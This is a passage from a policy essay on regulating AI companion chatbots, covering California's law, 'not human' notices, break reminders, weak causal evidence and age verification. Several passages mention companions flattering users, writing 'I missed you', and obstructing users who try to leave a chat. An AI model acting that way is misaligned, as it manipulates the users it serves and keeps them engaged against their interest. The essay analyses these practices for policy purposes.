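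How a law defines a companion chatbot matters as much as the rules it sets. In a UK survey that JCOTS cites, 78% of teenagers who used AI companions preferred ChatGPT. California's law covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which seems broad enough to include ChatGPT. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have been trying to shape new state rules to exempt some key products. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws while giving AI firms a duty of care.

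### Whether reminders would help

These laws most often require a notice that the companion is not human, which most adult users already know. The plain AI label in Ibrahim's experiment made no detectable difference, but it appeared in only one conversation. Repeated notices could have a different effect on someone with a long-standing companion.

A "not human" notice may also be the wrong message for users who accept that a companion is software but still worry that it gets lonely. If the companion then writes "I missed you", that message undoes whatever the notice achieved.

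Most companion users in the MIT survey kept their sessions under an hour, so a reminder after three hours of continuous use would almost never appear for them, even if they opened the app several times a day. The people in very long sessions who would see it may be the ones who need it most. One of the bills Virginia considered in 2026 would have required a pop-up every 30 minutes, which would have interrupted many ordinary conversations.

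A reminder that the companion is AI could also upset someone who turns to it at night because nobody else is awake, especially just after they disclose something painful. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning existing users to see no notice, a notice that the companion is AI, or a suggestion to take a break, and following them for several weeks. California puts the last two messages in the same notice, so separate groups are needed to distinguish their effects. The trial should measure distress right after each notice as well as attachment at the end, since a reminder might weaken the bond and still leave the user feeling worse.

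### Weak causal evidence and the case for leaving adults alone

JCOTS found "little scientific evidence supporting generalizable, population-level, causal connections" between design features and emotional harms. It attributes this to the newness of the technology and the many other influences involved. In the same summary, it also calls the harms "a product of" the technology and its design, a stronger claim than that finding supports.

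No trial has shown that these features make large numbers of people ill or isolated, so the commission's caution seems right. Its table of risky features includes sycophancy, humanlike design and obstacles to leaving, but has no separate entries for voice calls or pictures, for which there is even less evidence.

The commission nevertheless recommended legislation, because some people have suffered extreme harm and because voluntary promises by social media companies had mostly failed. It also wants companies to report incidents, so that lawmakers have better evidence for future decisions. These are reasonable grounds for requiring crisis protocols, which hardly affect most users, but weaker grounds for removing features that many adults enjoy and most apparently use without serious harm.

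Much of the published criticism concerns rules for children. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans have worked poorly for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Age checks also affect adults, since a company can't identify minors without checking everyone. The GUARD Act would require every user of a companion to have an account with a verified age. Some people would then have to link proof of identity to conversations about sex, illness or a failing marriage, and Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that those records can be put up for sale.

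Adults also have a free-speech argument against restrictions. JCOTS notes that American courts have protected the right to receive speech as well as to speak, though nobody yet knows how that applies to a companion's replies. Restrictions can themselves cause harm, as when Luka removed erotic role-play in 2023 and hurt adults who had not asked for protection.

Some of the commission's options avoid most of these objections. One is to let every user leave a chat without obstruction. This gives adults more freedom, and De Freitas's farewell experiments provide direct evidence that obstruction keeps users in the chat. Another is to make a less sycophantic and less humanlike model the default but let users with accounts switch on the intimate features, so an adult who wants a flirtatious companion could still have one. If Luka had handled its 2023 update this way, existing users could have kept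 the companions they knew while new users started with a more restrained one.
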